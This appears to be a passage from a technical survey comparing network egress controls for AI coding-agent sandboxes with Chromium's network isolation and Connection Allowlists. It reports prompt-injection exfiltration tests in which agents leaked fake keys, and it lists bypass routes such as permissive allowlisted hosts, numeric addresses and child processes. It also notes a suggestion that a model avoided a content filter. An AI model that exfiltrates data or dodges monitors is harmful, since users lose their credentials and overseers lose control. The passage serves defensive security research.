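Researchers have published few measurements of network controls for coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper under network egress control. More work appeared later that year, but in much of it developers tested new systems they had built themselves.

In one of the clearer comparisons, Lan and colleagues gave the agent the same kind of malicious page 30 times under each defence and counted the runs in which data reached their server.

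| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 30 of 30 |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 20 of 30 |
| Both the tags and the warning | 17 of 30 |
| A domain allowlist | 0 of 30 |

The model tried to send the data in all 30 runs with the allowlist, and the allowlist stopped every attempt. The team had chosen a destination that was not on the list, so the experiment did not test uploads to an attacker's account at an approved host. Still, the result shows that a network limit can be much more reliable than a warning to the model.

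Nothing got past the content filters either, but the reason is unclear. With a filter for random-looking text in place, the model never attempted an upload, so the test cannot show how well that filter blocks them. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because of the monitoring, but they do not explain how it would have known about the filter.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, compared four sandboxes, two of them its own. The company told agents to attack a test project that contained fake API keys. In Claude Code's sandbox on macOS, the agent sent the whole key file to an outside server. TNG ran the test in bypass mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy in that mode allows unlisted hosts unless the user or administrator has locked the allowlist. The upload therefore shows how little bypass mode protects,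 not that the agent defeated an allowlist.

TNG's own container-based sandbox used a filtering proxy to keep the network closed and replaced the file of keys with an empty one. That is a good result, but TNG knew its own tools well and had good reason to configure them carefully. TNG also tested nono, an open-source sandbox, and found that it needed careful configuration to restrict the network. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares nono with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

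Controls can also interfere with each other. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an attempt to put nono's domain filter around both Claude Code and Codex. Codex already had its own local proxy, and the two proxies conflicted when both tried to listen for connections on the machine. The testers could not resolve the conflict, so they ran Codex without nono's filter.

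Claude Code could connect to Anthropic's API through the filter only after the testers allowed `*.datadoghq.com` as well as Anthropic's servers. Datadog accepts logs from any customer with an account, so allowing its domain also opened a possible route for stolen data.

These failures are easier to catch before the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict limits, runs probes in every new sandbox. Some try forbidden connections directly, and others try to get around the proxy with a numeric address, an unusual port or a child process. The rest check that permitted connections still work. If a required probe fails, the testers discard the sandbox and start another. The probes check whether the proxy enforces its list of 205 domains. But the list comes from Claude Code's broad cloud default, so it probably still includes hosts where a stranger can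 open an account.

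## The browser's network service and the agent's proxy compared

Chromium's network service and a coding agent's local proxy both have the network access that a confined program lacks. The network service mainly controls which sites' data a page can read, while the proxy controls which hosts a command can contact.

| | Chromium's network service | A coding agent's local proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Interface for the confined program | A fixed set of typed messages, sent through a pipe that the browser process has configured | General proxy protocols, CONNECT and SOCKS5 |
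| What the rules refer to | The origin of the page making the request | The destination's hostname, sometimes with a port |
| Destinations allowed by default | Any public host | Hosts on the list, plus any that the user approves |
| Control over reading replies | CORS and ORB limit what a page receives from other sites | None; a command can read anything that an allowed host returns |
| Who encrypts the traffic | The network service, so it can read every request | The command, so the proxy reads requests only if it terminates TLS |
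| Where credentials sit | Cookies in the network service; other tokens often in the renderer | Usually in files and variables that commands can read, unless the user masks them |
| Who looks up hostnames | The network service, with help from the browser process on some systems | The proxy |
| Sandbox around the mediator | Always on for macOS; off, absent or uncertain elsewhere | None that Anthropic or OpenAI has described |

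### Two stolen tokens

Suppose an attacker takes over the renderer for `https://notes.example.org` and finds an access token in its memory. Suppose also that a malicious build script in an agent's sandbox reads a GitHub token from an environment variable. Each tries to send its token to `collector.example`, a server the attacker runs.

The build script cannot connect directly, so it requests a tunnel through the proxy. Because `collector.example` is not on the allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection or prompts the user, and the token leaves only if the user approves the host. Claude Code's proxy checks the list before it looks up a name, so the attempt does not leak anything through DNS either.

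The renderer cannot connect directly either, but it can send a request through its factory. The network service checks the request's stated origin, finds that it matches the page's real origin, and sends the request. CORS may prevent the page from reading the reply, but the attacker already has the token.

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists what an attacker who has compromised a renderer should be unable to do, such as read another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. A new way around one of these protections counts as a security bug and may earn a reward. The list does not include sending a page's own data to an outside server, and Chromium's developers do not treat that as a failure.

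Suppose both attackers try to upload to `storage.example.com`, where they have an account. By default, neither design stops them. The proxy opens the tunnel because the host is on the agent's list, and it cannot determine whose folder receives the token. The network service also sends the renderer's request.

Keeping the token out of the confined process would help in both cases. If the user masked the GitHub token for use only at `api.github.com`, the build script would upload a placeholder. If the notes site kept its token in an HttpOnly cookie, the token would not be in the renderer's memory.

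Chromium protects better against an attacker who wants data from another site. CORS, ORB and the origin lock keep a compromised renderer from reading, for example, the user's bank account page. A hostile command in an agent's sandbox faces no comparable limit and can usually read other projects' credentials from the disk.

These protections have gaps too. According to Chromium's threat model, a compromised renderer may still be able to read images and generic binary files from other sites. Protection of SameSite cookies is also unfinished, and the threat model suggests that a trustworthy record of which origin started each request is probably not enough.

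### Why Chromium can use a narrower interface

Chromium's developers write the code on both sides of the boundary. The renderer, the browser process and the network service ship in the same release, so the developers can replace a socket in the renderer with a message and change both ends together. Chromium's *network context.mojom* (2018), an interface file they have kept updating, defines the type of every value in these messages. It also reserves some operations for the browser process, such as obtaining full control of cookies.

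Under this arrangement, a renderer supplies one URL, and the network service derives the names in the DNS query, the SNI field and the Host header from it. According to Chromium's threat model, the service rejects a request in which the renderer tries to set the Host header itself. A page therefore cannot use domain fronting by putting a different name in that header. An agent's proxy, by contrast, has to decrypt the traffic to detect such a mismatch.

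The network service also sets up TLS itself, so it can read the path and headers without a substitute certificate. Decrypting proxies need one, and some programs reject it. The certificate check happens outside the renderer, so an attacker who takes over the renderer cannot switch it off. A command in an agent's sandbox usually does its own check, so a hostile command can skip it.

An agent's developers cannot redesign the programs it runs. Thousands of tools, including pip, git and npm, have their own networking code that opens sockets directly. Many of these tools already support proxies, so they work with a local proxy unchanged. But the proxy receives only a request for a tunnel to a host, which doesn't show whether the tool will download a package or publish one.

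When a company writes both ends of the connection, it can use a narrower interface. For example, Claude Code's WebFetch tool takes a page's URL instead of opening a tunnel, and the GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud version inspects git operations and limits pushes to the current branch. But each of these interfaces handles only one kind of work, and a build may need dozens.

A process behind a narrow interface can still be attacked through it. An attacker who controls a renderer can send malformed messages to the network service, and the memory fault Google fixed in Chrome's Windows network code in 2026 could have let such an attacker escape the renderer's sandbox. A local proxy handles fewer kinds of input, but its protocols let the command supply any hostname, which is how Claude Code's hostname flaw arose.

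### Browsers begin to restrict destinations

Browsers have three controls over where a page may connect. Two come from the website and protect its own data, and the third protects devices on the user's network.

#### Content Security Policy's `connect-src`

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit what it may load or run. One rule, `connect-src`, lists the hosts that the page's scripts may contact through `fetch()`, WebSockets and similar functions. The major browsers have supported CSP for years, although *Content Security Policy Level 3* still lists features that W3C, the web standards body, may drop before finishing this version.

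`connect-src` does not cover everything a page can request. Images and fonts have separate rules, and a request for either can carry a token in its URL. West argues in *Connection Allowlists* that this division makes little sense for preventing leaks, because data lost through a font request is as damaging as data lost through an image request. CSP also does not fully cover some kinds of connection. West's examples are DNS prefetching, in which the browser looks up a host before the page needs it, and WebRTC, which carries video calls between browsers. `connect-src` also does not stop a script from navigating the tab to an attacker's address.

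Sources disagree about whether CSP's `connect-src` checks redirects. *Connection Allowlist*, a post by Report URI, a company that collects reports of blocked requests, claims that `connect-src` lets an approved host redirect a request to an unapproved one. West's draft says that CSP checks every step of a redirect. West is also an editor of the CSP standard, so the draft is more likely to be right.

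Chromium checks `connect-src` mainly in Blink, its page-rendering engine, which runs inside the renderer process. The rule can therefore stop a malicious script but not an attacker who has taken over that process. Chromium's threat model does not list `connect-src` among the protections that should survive such a takeover.

Mozilla also gives `connect-src` a lower priority than the main barriers between sites. In *Bug 1966927*, about a way around `connect-src` in Firefox, a developer saw no need to rush the fix into an earlier release because the bug was of moderate severity. The fix would have been more urgent if the bug had bypassed the same-origin policy, which keeps sites from reading each other's data.

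#### The Local Network Access prompt

Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has asked the user for permission before a public website connects to a device on the local network. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* quotes the prompt as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." The prompt is meant to stop websites from sending commands to routers and printers or mapping the user's network.

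Chrome 145 later split the permission in two, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* explains that the new `loopback-network` permission covers programs on the user's own machine. A user can therefore let a site contact a printer without letting it contact a database on that machine.

Coverage has grown more slowly. In June 2025, Chrome for Developers (2025) said the restrictions did not cover WebSockets, WebTransport (a newer kind of two-way connection) or WebRTC. Chrome 147 extended them to WebSockets in April 2026, according to Visualware (2026), a maker of network-testing software that the change affected. Firefox and Safari did not enforce these restrictions at that time. It is unclear whether Chrome's restrictions now cover WebTransport and WebRTC.

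Chromium enforces the limit in the network service, using the numeric address of the connection, so a public hostname that resolves to 127.0.0.1 does not get around it. Claude Code and Codex check addresses for the same reason. These checks do not stop a token from being sent to `collector.example`, because it has a public address.

#### Connection Allowlists

The third control, a list of approved destinations, is much closer to an agent's allowlist. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 152* (2026) records its release on 25 August 2026 for desktop systems and Android.

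Suppose the notes site approves its own origin and `https://storage.example.com/team-a/*`. Chromium then handles a script's request as follows:

1. The site sends the list in a header with the page.
2. The browser process registers the list with the network service under a random identifier, and puts the same identifier in the parameters of the page's factory.
3. The renderer sends a request through the factory. The network service finds the list and compares the whole URL with it, including the path.
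4. If nothing matches, the service blocks the request before connecting. It can also report the attempt to an address that the site has chosen.

With this list, the renderer can no longer send the token to `collector.example` or upload it to a stranger's folder at `storage.example.com`, because the folder's path does not match. An agent's proxy can distinguish between folders on the same host only by decrypting traffic. The browser's list covers only URLs, so it would not help on a service where a key inside the request determines the account.

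The check for ordinary requests still works if an attacker takes over the renderer, because the attacker cannot remove the identifier from the factory. *Block subresource and worker requests redirects* (West and Sharma, 2026) puts the check on redirected requests in the network service, and *Enforce network restrictions on navigations* (Sharma, 2026) puts the check on navigations in the browser process. An early version of the navigation change let scripts go back to a page outside the allowlist, because blocking the move crashed the browser. Chromium had covered this case by the time it announced a public trial in March.

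By default, the list blocks all redirects and WebRTC connections. Helme explains in *connection allowlist a network firewall built into the browser* that an approved server controls where it redirects a request, so a request to an approved address can end up at an unapproved one. WebRTC finds its addresses during the connection, so a list of URL patterns cannot describe them in advance. A site can allow either with a setting in the header.

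##### What happens when something is missing

If the developers of an agent's sandbox forget a kind of connection, it does not work, because the operating system blocks everything except the route to the proxy. In Chromium, each networking function has to look up the list, and the network service does not check the list if it is not given an identifier. A comment in the interface file warns developers to pass the identifier whenever they add a function that sends a request.

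Chromium had to add these checks one function at a time. Chromestatus's March notice, *Intent to Experiment* (2026), lists WebRTC, WebTransport and WebSockets as still to come. Blocking everything first would have been safer, but it would have broken websites in ways the developers could not easily predict.

A mistake in the header can have the same effect. Under the parsing rules in West's draft, if a site leaves out the parentheses around the patterns, the browser ignores the whole list and the page can connect anywhere. If a pattern is invalid, the browser skips only that pattern, which makes the list stricter. Chrome reports such errors in its developer tools. Chromium's *connection allowlist* (2025) treats a correctly written empty list as the strictest possible, blocking everything, whereas sandbox-runtime originally treated an empty list as no restriction.

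An allowlist that omits a necessary host can break whatever depends on it. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that users may be unable to sign in through another company, such as an identity provider, unless the site also lists that company's addresses. Similarly, package installs may fail if a developer allows `pypi.org` but forgets the host for package files.

##### Who writes the list

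A website sets its own Connection Allowlist in a header, and the user cannot add one. The allowlist can protect an honest notes site from a malicious advertisement or a compromised script library. But if the site's operator wants to copy a confidential report that a user has pasted in, the operator can leave out the header or list their own collection server. A coding agent's allowlist comes from the user or the user's company, so it applies even when the author of the confined program is hostile.

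A prototype would bring the browser closer to that arrangement. According to Chromium's *Intent to Prototype*, a page could impose a list on a widget that it embeds from another site. The widget's author would then have to work within limits chosen by the page's author rather than by the user.

The list also applies to one page rather than a whole site. West warns that a malicious script may find another page from the same site with a looser list, or open one in a new window, and send the data from there. An attacker who has taken over the renderer may have an easier route because that process may already hold the other page's factory. West suggests isolating the restricted page from the rest of its site where possible.

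West's proposal is still an unofficial draft outside the W3C's standards process. When the trial began, neither Mozilla nor the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, had taken a position on it. After the August release, Report URI still described it as a Chromium-only feature. A site therefore cannot rely on the list to protect Firefox and Safari users, and still needs CSP for them.

### Did agent sandboxes copy the browser?

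OpenAI drew on Chromium when it decided what a confined Codex process may do on macOS. In a comment at the top of the Seatbelt rules in Codex's 2025 source code, OpenAI credits Chrome's sandbox policy as their inspiration and links to the relevant Chromium files. The additional rules for commands with network access refer to Chromium's rules for its network process.

Those comments concern only the operating-system limits. The proxy more closely resembles the ones that companies have used for decades to control employees' internet access. It uses the same protocols, which many command-line tools already supported. Chromium itself can connect through such a proxy.

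Other similarities are weak evidence of copying. Chromium and the coding agents both use Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp on Linux, but those systems provide few other suitable facilities. The idea of giving a risky process few privileges and having another process act for it is older than Chrome. OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, adopted this design in 2002.

There is also no good evidence that the browser's new list copies coding agents' allowlists. West presents Connection Allowlists as a simpler and more complete replacement for part of CSP, which let websites restrict their pages' connections long before coding agents had sandboxes.
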